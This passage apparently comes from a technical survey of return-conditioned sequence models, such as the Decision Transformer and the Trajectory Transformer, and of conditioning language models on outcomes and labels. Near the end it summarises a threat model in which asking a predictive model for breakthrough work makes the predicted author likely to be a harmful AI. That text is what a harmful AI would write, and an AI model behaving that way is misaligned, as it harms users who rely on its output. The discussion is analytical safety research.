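Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the demand for competence at every goal. They prove that, for any δ below 1, every suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state breaks the bound at some deep enough goal. This is a narrow class of policies, since goals with several steps often require memory. Their broader point is more persuasive. An agent on a shopping website may depend on correct predictions about logging in and submitting the order, yet succeed despite false predictions about pages it never visits.

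They therefore study one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. For the climb, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is about 0.03. However, their algorithm needs the true probability to certify the estimate, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment that is already known.

Full observability is a more serious restriction for text, where the reader rarely has the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only observations and may act at random, provided that δ is below ½. Oddly, the goals in this extension refer to the hidden states, so an agent may reach one without being able to tell. The best strategy in the proof is to choose the first action carefully and then move at random until the required events happen, which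 works only because delay is not penalized. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying dynamics. An agent in a text game seems closer to this second case, because it learns only what the game prints.

MuZero is consistent with the theorem, because it pursues a single goal in each game. Grimm and colleagues analyze the model itself and reach a similar conclusion, that it must be accurate when it serves a wide variety of goals. A model can leave out most of the dynamics if it serves one task, but not if it must serve every policy and every value function.

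Neither result shows that a pretrained language model has accurate dynamics. The theorem assumes an agent that already reaches its goals, whereas pretraining produces a predictor. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem as a reason to train language models explicitly as world models. But the theorem implies only that a general agent must already contain a model, and experiments are needed to show whether separate training in prediction would make it a better agent.

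The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes judging a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. This test differs from the one used in pretraining, as the table shows.

| | Pretrained language model | World model for control |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the next token, whatever it describes | future observations and rewards (Dreamer 4), or only rewards, values and policies (MuZero) |
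| Data | text by many writers, mostly without rewards or marked actions | trajectories with actions and rewards, from the agent's own play (MuZero) or from recordings (Dreamer 4) |
| Treatment of actions | tokens to predict, which also serve as evidence about the writer | inputs that the agent chooses, including ones that are rare in the data |
| Test of success | log loss on new text | the return the agent earns in the real environment |

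## What does the Decision Transformer learn from recorded trajectories?

An agent can also choose actions with a sequence model that neither plans nor estimates values. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from recordings to predict a player's next action, given how much reward the player went on to collect. To get good play, the user asks for a high reward. The Decision Transformer is the best-known return-conditioned model and an example of *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying out actions itself.

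### From recordings to actions

Chen and colleagues write each recorded trajectory as

R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

where s is a state, a is an action and R_t is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. A recording includes the whole game, so the researchers can calculate every return-to-go before training starts. A transformer then reads the last K steps and predicts, at each state, the action that the player took. The loss covers only these actions. It is a log loss if the player chose from a list of actions and a squared error if the actions are numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

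The trained model plays as follows:

1. The user sets a target return, such as 3,600 for a simulated hopping robot, and supplies the starting state.
2. The model predicts an action. The real environment carries it out and supplies a reward and the next state.
3. A program subtracts the reward from the target. After a reward of 3, the new target is 3,597. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat until the game ends.

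In the key game, suppose that some players have looked under the mat, found nothing and have two commands left. Of these players, 60% look in the vase, and three quarters of those then open the door, for a return of 1. The other 40% do something else and end with 0. If h is the history so far, Bayes' rule gives the action probabilities that a well-trained model learns:

P(a|h, R) = P(a|h) × P(R|h, a) / P(R|h)

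With a target of 1, the probability of "look in vase" is 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.45 = 1. With a target of 0, it is 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.55, or about 0.27. P(a|h) is the behaviour policy, and P(R|h, a) depends on both the rules of the game and what the recorded players tended to do afterwards. The model therefore has to learn how well each action tended to turn out, but it doesn't have to learn to predict the game's reply.

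### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of 20 points joined by one-way links. The task is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, and the reward is −1 at every point except the goal, where it is 0. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each.

Suppose one walk goes from S to X, back to S, on to Y and then to the goal. Its returns-to-go are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The detour to X wastes two steps, but on the second visit to S, where the return-to-go is −2, the walker takes the direct route. From this, a model can learn that at S, with a target of −2, the next step is Y.

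A user may not know the length of the shortest path, so in this experiment the model also learned to predict the return-to-go. The researchers then shifted its predictions towards short paths by multiplying the probability of a path of length k by (11 − k)^10. If the model gives a six-step path a probability of 0.2 and a two-step path 0.05, the two-step path becomes about 89 times as likely as the six-step one. A length that the model gives a probability of zero stays at zero.

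The resulting paths were nearly as short as possible. Many already appeared within a random walk, but 15.8% were new, and the model had put them together from pieces of different walks.

### Robots, video games and a distant door

The main tests used D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. The table averages the scores for three robots that have to run or hop, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. "Cloning" is plain imitation of every recorded action. CQL (conservative Q-learning) learns to estimate the future reward from each action and keeps its estimates low for actions missing from the data.

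| Recordings | Cloning | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| The training history of an agent up to that level | 22.9 | 40.5 | 62.0 |
| Half from a mediocre policy, half from an expert | 58.7 | 90.7 | 100.8 |
| Average | 47.7 | 63.9 | 74.7 |

The lead over CQL is less certain than it looks, because Chen and colleagues took the CQL scores from the paper that introduced CQL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) reports an average of 77.6 for CQL on version 2 of the recordings, which is higher than the Decision Transformer's average. The lead over cloning comes entirely from the mixed recordings. When a single policy produced all the data, asking for a high return gave no advantage over cloning.

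On four Atari games, the training data were 1% of another agent's recorded play. The Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL at Breakout (267.5 to 211.1) and Seaquest (2.5 to 1.7), slightly lower at Pong (106.1 to 111.9) and much lower at Qbert (15.4 to 104.2). These scores are percentages of a professional player's score, averaged over three training runs, and the Breakout scores varied widely between runs.

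The Decision Transformer beat CQL most clearly in Key-to-Door, a grid game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, then crosses an empty second room to reach a door in the third, where it earns a reward only if it has the key. From 10,000 recordings of random play, the Decision Transformer learned to succeed 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL, 1.6% for cloning and 3.1% for random play. CQL has to pass information about the reward backwards one step at a time, through many steps that don't affect it. In the Decision Transformer's training data, the return-to-go records the final outcome alongside every action, including picking up the key.

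The same difference appeared when the researchers withheld all of a hopping robot's reward until the end of each recording. CQL had scored between 48 and 111 on the three sets of recordings, but with delayed rewards it scored between 2 and 9. The Decision Transformer's score dropped by at most 7 points on any set.

### Copying only the best runs

Discarding the poor recordings and cloning the rest is a simpler method that might explain these results. Chen and colleagues tested this. In Key-to-Door, cloning only the successful runs succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the Decision Transformer. On eight sets of robot recordings, cloning the best 10% of the data gave an average score of 56.7, also slightly higher than the Decision Transformer's, while cloning all the data gave 39.5.

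On Atari, where data were scarce, cloning the best 10% scored only 28.5 at Breakout and 2.5 at Pong, compared with the Decision Transformer's 267.5 and 106.1. A tenth of such a small dataset is apparently too little to learn from. The Decision Transformer can also learn things from the poor games, such as how to read the screen, and still aim for the results of the good ones.

With plentiful data, the Decision Transformer does about as well as a method that picks out good runs and copies them. Neither method needs to predict what an action will cause. Chen and colleagues point out that cloning the best runs is unrealistic because finding the right percentage of runs to copy requires trials in the real environment. This is a fair objection, but the Decision Transformer also has a setting to choose, the target return. The researchers set it at half of expert level for one robot, because that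 worked better, and at about five times the best recorded score for two Atari games.

### A policy without a dynamics model

The standard Decision Transformer reads whole trajectories but is not trained to model its environment. Its loss does not penalise wrong predictions of states or rewards, and during play the real environment supplies both. Chen and colleagues call their architecture "fundamentally model-free" and compare it mainly with other model-free methods. They report that also training it to predict states or returns-to-go did not improve performance, but give no figures.

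A base language model has to predict the game's replies too, so in this respect it is closer to a dynamics model.

The Decision Transformer seems to use earlier steps to infer what kind of play it is continuing. When the researchers let it see only the latest step, its score at Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5, even though one step already included several video frames. They suggest that earlier steps reveal which recorded policy is playing, and that this would make the next action easier to predict.

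In a separate experiment on Key-to-Door, a version of the Decision Transformer was trained to predict returns as well as actions. Its estimate of the chance of success changed as the game went on, and its attention concentrated on moments such as picking up the key. This version had learned something about consequences, but only about the final reward, so it could not have described the next room.

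### The Trajectory Transformer

Janner and colleagues trained a transformer to predict everything in the recording. Their Trajectory Transformer sorts each number in a state or action into a bin and treats the bin as a token. A robot described by ten numbers and driven by three motors needs 14 tokens per step, including one for the reward. The log loss covers every token, as in a language model, so one network learns the behaviour policy, the dynamics and the rewards. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes the Trajectory Transformer from the Decision Transformer by this difference in the loss and by its use of planning.

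Janner and colleagues adapted *beam search*, a standard way of generating text, for planning. Ordinary beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Their version samples likely continuations of the trajectory and keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go. The agent carries out the first action of the best trajectory and then plans again. The candidate actions come from the model's predictions of what the recorded players would do, so the search rarely considers actions that the data do not cover. This reduces a common risk in planning, which is choosing a trajectory only because the model wrongly predicts a high return for it.

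The same network can be trained to reach a chosen state instead of a reward. The researchers put the desired final state at the front of every sequence, so the model learns to predict routes to it. In a test with four connected rooms, the agent reached its goals although the data contained no rewards.

For a simulated humanoid robot, the model's rollouts still looked like real ones after 100 steps, whereas a standard set of one-step models went wrong within a few dozen. However, the recordings all came from one trained policy, and the model predicted that policy's actions as well as their effects. The test therefore measures accuracy only when the policy behaves as usual, which is easier than predicting the effects of actions the policy would never take. A version of the model that saw only the latest step did about as well as the full one, but the longer history helped more when the researchers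 hid half of each state at random.

The Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 on the D4RL robot tasks, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. Most of the gain came from the recordings of an agent's training history, where the averages were 72.0 and 62.0. With a different way of choosing the bins, the Trajectory Transformer's overall average fell to 72.6, below the Decision Transformer's. Predicting the dynamics therefore gave at best a modest advantage on these tasks. It was also slow, since the Trajectory Transformer could take several seconds to choose one action.

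The difference was much larger in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching the end of a maze and the recordings lack complete demonstrations. The Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 over five versions and scored zero in four of them. The Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0, but for this task Janner and colleagues replaced the model's own return estimates with a Q-function from another method, implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL alone averaged 63.2. Planning with the model clearly helped, but much of the lead over the Decision Transformer came from the Q-function.

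### Giving the policy a predicted future

A return describes the future poorly, because very different trajectories can have the same total reward. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the target return with a prediction of the next few steps. One part of the network compresses those steps in each recording into a list of numbers, and another part learns to predict a probability distribution over such lists from the history alone. The policy receives a sample from this distribution. This first stage of training needs no rewards. The agent then practises in the real environment with a new reward, guided by a network that estimates the value of its actions.

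The researchers tested several versions on four simulated robots with rewards that did not appear in the first stage. A Decision Transformer with return targets averaged 66.6. A version given a single predicted future instead of return targets averaged 75.8, and the full method averaged 87.3. Without guidance from the value network, the full method dropped to 80.4.

This is consistent with the finding by Chen and colleagues that predicting states brought no benefit, because they added prediction as a second task for the network, whereas Ni and colleagues give the prediction to the policy as an input. The test also favours predicted futures, since a target return gives a model little useful information when the reward has changed. The predictor estimates what the recorded players would probably do and experience next. It does not take the next action as an input, so an agent could not use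 it to compare two actions.

Some recent improvements involve no prediction of the future. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, take the return-to-go out of the sequence and blend it into the representation of the state or of the recent trajectory. This shortens the input by a third, and they estimate that it cuts the transformer's computation to about four ninths of the original amount. The model still learns to predict only actions. On the recordings that mix a mediocre policy with an expert, its average score was 104.9, compared with 100.8 for the original Decision Transformer.

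### Does the model exceed its demonstrators?

In *Simulators*, janus cites the Decision Transformer as a model that trained on random trajectories and reached the best results in offline reinforcement learning. This combines two separate groups of experiments. The leading D4RL and Atari scores came from training on recordings of agents that had learned at least something, and a third of the D4RL datasets were half expert play. Only the shortest-path and Key-to-Door experiments used random behaviour.

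Key-to-Door shows that a predictor can far exceed the average of its demonstrators, since random play succeeded 3.1% of the time and the model 94.6%. But at the 3.1% rate, about 310 of the 10,000 random runs would have succeeded, and copying those runs worked equally well. The model did no better than its best demonstrations. The D4RL results fit this reading, since the Decision Transformer scored the same as plain cloning when it learned from a single mediocre demonstrator.

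The new routes in the shortest-path task are better evidence for janus, because no demonstrator had taken them. Chen and colleagues also report that on Seaquest, the model sometimes extrapolated when asked for more than the best recorded score. However, the path task had only 20 points and no chance events, and the researchers had biased the model heavily towards short paths. In AntMaze, which also requires an agent to combine parts of different recordings, the Decision Transformer almost always failed.

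It is also unclear how far these results apply to language models. The Decision Transformer improves on its data because researchers labelled every step with its later reward and then prompted the model with a high reward. Ordinary text has only rough equivalents of these labels, such as the title "Walkthrough". The argument in *Simulators* also depends on a model learning which events follow which, whereas the standard Decision Transformer isn't trained to predict what follows an action. The Trajectory Transformer fits the argument better, although its most impressive result depended on a planner and a separate Q-function.

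### Starting from a language model

The Decision Transformer has nearly the same architecture as a GPT model, so researchers have tried starting its training from a language model's weights instead of random ones. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) trained a network the same size as the Decision Transformer on Wikipedia articles for six hours, then on the D4RL robot trajectories. Its average score was 78.3, compared with 74.7 for the original. Starting from GPT-2, a much larger model, gave 80.1. The Wikipedia model also reached its final performance on the robot tasks in about 45 minutes, while the original took about three hours.

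The robot data contain only numbers, such as joint positions, so it is unclear why pretraining on Wikipedia should help. Reid and colleagues suggest that text and trajectories have a similar sequential structure. A model pretrained to predict images pixel by pixel averaged only 3.7, which seems to support this idea. But scores fell by between a fifth and two fifths when the researchers froze the language model's weights and trained only the layers that convert inputs and outputs, so the pretrained weights were not enough by themselves.

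Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and found that the earlier method, which they call Wiki-RL, performed about as well as the Decision Transformer. Their own method, LaMo, starts from GPT-2 and adjusts it through small added matrices that make up 0.7% of its parameters. It also uses more flexible input and output layers and, in some tasks, continues training on text. The table gives average scores. The kitchen and reaching tasks give a reward only for success.

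| Task | Share of the recordings | Decision Transformer | Wiki-RL | LaMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three running robots | all | 57.9 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| Three running robots | 0.5% to 10% | 39.4 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| Kitchen and reaching tasks | all | 36.5 | 23.8 | 47.9 |
| Kitchen and reaching tasks | 1% to 50% | 16.7 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| Three Atari games | all | 182.6 | 78.2 | 226.0 |

LaMo helped most when recordings were scarce. With 0.5% of the data for a walking robot, it scored 66.9 and the Decision Transformer 16.7. With all the data for the running robots, LaMo's average was about the same as CQL's 63.1. Part of the disagreement about Wiki-RL may come from how the two groups measured success. Reid and colleagues stopped training early, whereas Shi and colleagues averaged the scores over the last fifth of training, which lowers the score of a method that gets worse as it overfits. *Pre-trained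 Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that language pretraining also helps models that receive a few example trajectories of a new task as a prompt.

Shi and colleagues also pretrained a network on Wikipedia text with the words shuffled. It was competitive with the ordinary Decision Transformer but did worse than LaMo on some tasks, so real word order seems to help at least on those tasks. In their Atari tests, the image model that had failed so badly for Reid and colleagues did nearly as well as the Decision Transformer, averaging 113.6 to its 117.7, while LaMo averaged 165.6. The benefit of pretraining on text probably comes from a general ability to find patterns in sequences, such as relating a token to similar ones several places earlier. It is less likely to come from knowledge of how the world responds to actions, since a network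 that receives only joint positions has little opportunity to use what it learned from text about kitchens.

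## When does asking for a good outcome produce good actions?

A return-conditioned model learns what players did before they collected a given return. This can differ from what its user should do to collect that return, because players sometimes do well through luck.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when they agree. Write β(a|s) for the behaviour policy, g for the return and f(s) for the return that the user asks for in state s. The state can include the whole history, so the analysis also covers the Decision Transformer. In this notation, the policy that Bayes' rule gives for a perfectly trained model is

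π_f(a|s) = β(a|s) × P(f(s)|s, a) / P(f(s)|s)

The model starts from what players usually did. It then raises the probability of an action if the requested return followed that action more often than it followed other actions. The formula doesn't include the action's average return.

### Three conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, a conditioned policy comes close to its target in games of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

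- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded trajectories have the requested return.
- *Near-determinism*: in every state, each action has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with a probability of at most ε.
- *A consistent target*: the target falls by each reward the agent receives, so that f(s) = f(s') + r. The Decision Transformer's program does this by subtraction.

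If J is the average return that the policy really earns, then

E[f(s_1)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

When ε is zero, the policy gets at least the return the user asked for, on average. If the user asks for the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. The starting state can still be random.

A small amount of chance quickly weakens the guarantee. In a game of 10 steps with ε = 0.001 and a maximum return of 10, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if one recording in ten reaches the target. If only one in a hundred does, the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return.

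### A lottery ticket and a sticking door

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two small examples of what can go wrong. In a version of the first, a player chooses between a sure payment of 0.9 and a lottery ticket that pays 1 with a probability of 0.1. The recorded players chose each half of the time. If the user asks for a return of 1, the probability of buying the ticket is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

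When asked for 1, the model always buys the ticket, because only ticket holders ever collected 1, and it earns 0.1 on average. Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know to request 0.9 even though the recordings contain higher returns.

In the second example, no requested return makes the model choose well. Suppose that a door sticks, that "pull door" opens it 90% of the time and "push door" 10% of the time, and that an open door is worth 1. The recorded players push in nine games out of ten. In 100 games, 10 players pull and 90 push, and 9 from each group get through, so half of the successes come from each command. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore pulls half of the time and earns 0.5 on average, whereas always pulling would earn 0.9. The only other return in the recordings is 0, and a model asked for that would push 99% of the time.

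Conditioning still helps a good deal here, since plain imitation of these players would earn only 0.18. But the model cannot distinguish a good command that few players tried from a bad command that many players tried and that worked for a few of them by luck. Cloning only the successful games has the same problem.

### Other players' later mistakes

P(g|s, a) also depends on what the recorded players did later in the game. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Picking three diamonds always wins. Picking a heart first wins half the time, whatever the later picks are, and every other sequence loses.

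If the recorded players pick at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model asked for a win therefore starts with a diamond only one time in three. But after starting with a diamond, it would pick two more diamonds, because every recorded winner who started that way did. The model chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence* and suggest it may help explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well.

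This example also depends on chance. If a first heart always gave ½, only three diamonds would produce a return of 1, and a model asked for 1 would always pick them.

### Combining parts of different games

Even in a game without chance, the recordings may not include the best return. Suppose again that some players find the key and then wander off, while others start with the key and open the door. Combining the two halves, which researchers call *stitching*, would solve the game. A method that estimates values, such as Q-learning, can do this. It learns from the second group that having the key is worth 1, then passes that value back to the step that finds the key.

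A return-conditioned model learns from the totals of whole trajectories. No recorded player who started without the key earned a return of 1, so P(1|s) is zero at the start and the formula gives 0/0. The network's behavior then depends on how it extrapolates. The user could ask for a return of 0 until the player has the key and then for 1, but would have to know the solution already. Even this change of target would not help a model that reads the whole history, because no recorded player who found the key during the game then opened the door.

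Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated ball that has to get round a wall to a goal. In some recordings the ball went from the start towards the wall's open side, and in others it went from there to the goal. A simple network conditioned only on the desired return and the current position did almost as well as value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The simple network had apparently followed the usual route until it reached positions from which some recordings led to the goal. It also failed after the researchers added recordings in which the ball left the start in the wrong direction.

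In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that the problem is general. For any return-conditioned method that looks only at the current state, there is a game without chance, and a set of recordings covering every action in every state, on which the method falls at least ½ short of the best return. Their proof uses two games with different rewards that produce the same return labels, so the method must fail on at least one. Their similar result for the Decision Transformer relies on an assumption about how the model handles unfamiliar histories. These proofs show that stitching isn't guaranteed, but it can still happen in particular cases, so they are compatible with the new routes that Chen and colleagues found in their shortest-path task. The graph in that task was so small that the data probably contained a good continuation from nearly every point.

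### How many recordings it takes

The best return may also be in the data but extremely rare. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first move leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, the right move gives a reward of 1 each time, but the recorded players make it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, the right move gives a reward of 0.5, and they make it half the time.

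A total of k requires k right moves on the better branch, with a probability proportional to 0.1^k. On the worse branch it requires 2k right moves, with a probability proportional to 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k. A request for a total of 3 therefore favours the worse branch by about 16 to 1. The better branch is more likely only for totals above H/2, which the worse branch cannot reach. Fewer than one recording in 10^(H/2) has such a total, so a game of 20 steps would need at least ten billion recordings. A value-based method needs only enough examples of each separate move.

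A similar effect occurred with a ball that wandered at random around a plane with a goal in the middle. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned models learned to reach it. When a ring around the goal carried a penalty, most walks that crossed the goal lost more reward in the ring than they gained in the goal, and the models never learned to earn a positive return.

Value-based methods also have weaknesses, such as unstable training. The Decision Transformer did better than they did on a robot task with only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations. It seems best suited to small sets of good recordings from predictable environments.

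### Taking luck out of the target

One remedy for chance in the environment is to give the model a target that does not depend on it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) sorts the recorded trajectories into groups that reflect what the player did but not how lucky the player was, then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. In the sticking-door game, every "pull" recording would be labelled 0.9 and every "push" recording 0.1, whether or not the door opened. A model asked for 0.9 would then always pull.

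In a small gambling game, this method earned an average of 1.0, compared with −0.02 for ordinary return conditioning. In the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, this method scored 0.81 and return conditioning scored 0.57.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two groups of players may behave quite differently but earn the same average return, and a model asked for that average would mix their actions. Their method describes each trajectory's future with a learned code z and trains the policy to predict actions from the history and z. A penalty discourages z from containing information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and the action provide. For the sticking door, z could record that the player pulled but not that the door opened.

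If z meets this requirement exactly and training is otherwise perfect, the average return recorded for each code equals the return the policy earns when given that code. To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and uses the code with the highest estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on a game with the same probabilities as the sticking door. The method learned from 1,000 recorded choices to take the better action, while return conditioning and cloning the successes both favored neither action. On a grid where the agent often slides sideways, the method made little difference when the recordings came from a nearly expert player, but had a clear advantage when most of the recorded moves were random. The researchers say the method does not solve stitching.

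### Stitching with a dynamics model

Zhou and colleagues solve the stitching problem by adding what the Decision Transformer lacks, a dynamics model. Their method has four steps:

1. Train one network to imitate the recorded players and another to predict the next state and reward.
2. Run the two together to produce imagined trajectories.
3. Keep only the trajectories with a higher predicted return than any recording.
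4. Train a return-conditioned policy on the trajectories that remain.

In the key game, the imitation network would sometimes find the key and then open the door, because other players with a key opened it. The imagined trajectories would therefore include complete solutions that no player had recorded.

The researchers tested this on a maze and three robot-arm tasks. The maze recordings contained a long detour to the goal and a short path that stopped partway. The best return in these recordings was 71.8. In the robot tasks, some recordings showed only the first half of the job, such as opening a drawer, and others only the second half, such as taking out an object.

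| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | With a dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (average return) | 57.2 | 34.8 | 91.5 |
| Put an object in a tray | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| Take an object from a closed drawer | 0% | 11% | 51% |
| Take an object from a blocked drawer | 0% | 34% | 68% |

The dynamics model accounts for only part of the improvement. The imitation network alone succeeded 61% of the time with the blocked drawer, but only 7% with the tray. The method is also risky when outcomes depend on chance, because keeping only the imagined trajectories with exceptional returns selects those in which the simulated player was lucky or the model made a mistake in the player's favour. Zhou and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem.

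### Asking again and again

An agent that can play the real game can also remedy this by training again on its own successes. In the sticking-door game, pulling is nine times as likely to succeed as pushing, so each round of training multiplies the odds of pulling by nine. The probability of pulling rises from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.9, then about 0.99. Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy in any finite game that ends in either success or failure, provided the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

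A small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses scored 0.57 when it moved first against an opponent that moved at random, with a draw counted as half a win. Asking it for a win raised its score to 0.71, and two rounds of further training on its own games raised it to 0.83. Most of the gain from retraining came in the first round.

### Tags for good and bad text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to language models. The researchers used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence, or every line of code, in a model's training text. They put a "good" marker before segments that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict the text given the markers, and the researchers then started it with the "good" marker when generating text. They compare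 the method to the Decision Transformer.

They trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as telephone numbers, and to follow a style guide for Python code. According to the scorer, the average probability that a sample was toxic fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. The model trained with markers was also better than an ordinary one at resisting prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, and did about as well on other language tasks. Adding the markers only after ordinary pretraining reduced toxicity much less. But the same scorer was used to label the training text and evaluate the results, so the experiment could not detect toxic text that the scorer misses.

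*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea of prompting with a label to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes for their source, and applies it to the web addresses of documents. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) notes that it had been unclear how such training affects a model when it is used without the labels.

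*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a label can help, using a hypothetical training set that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make the rest read like Reddit too. If the user supplies the source, the earlier text no longer has this effect.

Castillo and colleagues replaced the two markers with 844 labels for features of meaning and style, obtained with a tool that breaks down another language model's activations into recognisable features. The labels enter through a separate part of the network, which the text cannot alter. A label lowers the log loss only if it adds information that the preceding text lacks, so the researchers joined pieces of different documents to make that text less informative. Their model with 3 billion parameters followed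 the labels even when an opponent chose prompts to counteract them. When the researchers tried prompting and adjusting activations on ordinary models of similar size, both methods failed under the same attacks. A smaller version of their model also beat an ordinary model with the same training recipe and number of parameters, so differences in training data do not fully explain the result.

### Outcomes inside and outside the text

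Toxicity, code style and the features used by Castillo and colleagues are all properties of the text itself. This suggests a rule for when conditioning a language model on an outcome should work. The rule is an inference from the theorem, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues did not apply to language models.

When each token counts as an action, the dynamics are deterministic because they only append the token to the text. If a scoring program calculates the reward from the finished text, the reward is deterministic too. ε is therefore zero, and a perfectly trained model asked for good text will produce text that the scoring program rates as good. The same is true of a proof that a computer can check, or code that has to pass a fixed set of tests.

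Other outcomes depend on events after the text is written. Suppose half of all investment newsletters recommend a savings account and the other half recommend a single risky share, which doubles in value 5% of the time and otherwise loses half its value. A user asks a model for a newsletter whose readers doubled their money. Every such newsletter in the training data recommended a risky share, so the model does too. Readers who follow this advice will have on average 57.5% of their money left (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.5). The model has accurately described the newsletters that succeeded, but a new newsletter with the same advice still has only a 5% chance of doubling its readers' money. Labels such as votes, sales or citations probably have a milder form of this problem, since they depend partly on quality and partly on chance.

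A request can be hard to fulfil even when chance plays no part. In the example of the web page that begins with a hash, a program can check whether the text that follows is correct, but no model can feasibly find that text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a second theorem, for imperfectly trained models, in which the upper limit on the loss is proportional to 1/α. Other things being equal, this limit is a hundred times as large for a target that one recording in a thousand reaches as for a target that one in ten reaches.

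Asking for an outcome also distorts the environment's replies when a language model writes them. Suppose that transcripts of the sticking-door game carry the title "The door opens at the first try". After this title, a well-trained model writes "push door" half of the time and always follows it with "The door opens." This is correct for transcripts with that title, but in the real game pushing works only 10% of the time. Anyone using the model as a simulator therefore has to keep the outcome out of the prompt. Hafner and colleagues took a similar precaution by hiding the policy's task from the part of Dreamer 4 that predicts the video.

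### Asking for experts and breakthroughs

Users often ask for good work indirectly, by stating that an expert wrote the text. This conditions the model on the writer instead of the outcome, which is safer when skill is a lasting trait that shows in the writing. It is less safe when the writer's reputation came from luck, as with a fund manager known for one exceptional year. An expert may also know facts that the model does not, as the writers of the walkthroughs did.

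Such requests also have a limit, because the factor β(a|s) in the formula still gives more weight to whatever is common in the model's training text. A 2022 forum post, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, describes this as selection by likelihood instead of optimality. If asked for a large number of paperclips, a predictive model would describe somebody buying them in a shop, whereas an optimiser might look for the plan that produces the most paperclips. The post presents this difference as a possible safety advantage, and considers using a powerful model to predict what a superhuman AI safety researcher would write.

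*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a request for more impressive work is a request for something less likely, and that this brings additional risk. One danger is that the most probable source of such work is a harmful AI. For example, suppose that a model gives a 1% probability to a future document having been written by a harmful AI and 99% to a human author. Suppose also that such an AI would produce a particular breakthrough half of the time and a human one time in a thousand. Once the user asks for a document containing the breakthrough, the probability that an AI wrote it is

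0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

It would stay at 1% for a document that either author would be equally likely to write. Even a perfectly accurate prediction can be dangerous to use, because the text would be what a harmful AI would write. Whether a real model would make this inference depends on what it has learned about who could produce such work.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that asking a model to predict a world in which things go well can still be much better than simply hoping that they will, if the model gives a probability well below 50% to a harmful superintelligent AI already existing.

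## How accurately do language models predict what a text environment will do next?

Researchers measure prediction accuracy by cutting off a recorded trajectory just after an action, asking a language model for the environment's reply, and comparing its prediction with what the real environment printed. A language model used as a dynamics model in this way is called a *text world model*.

The comparison is only fair if the model has enough information to predict the reply. At the start of the key game, even a perfect model would correctly predict the result of "look under mat" only half the time. Many tests therefore use environments with little randomness, and some put the hidden facts into the prompt.

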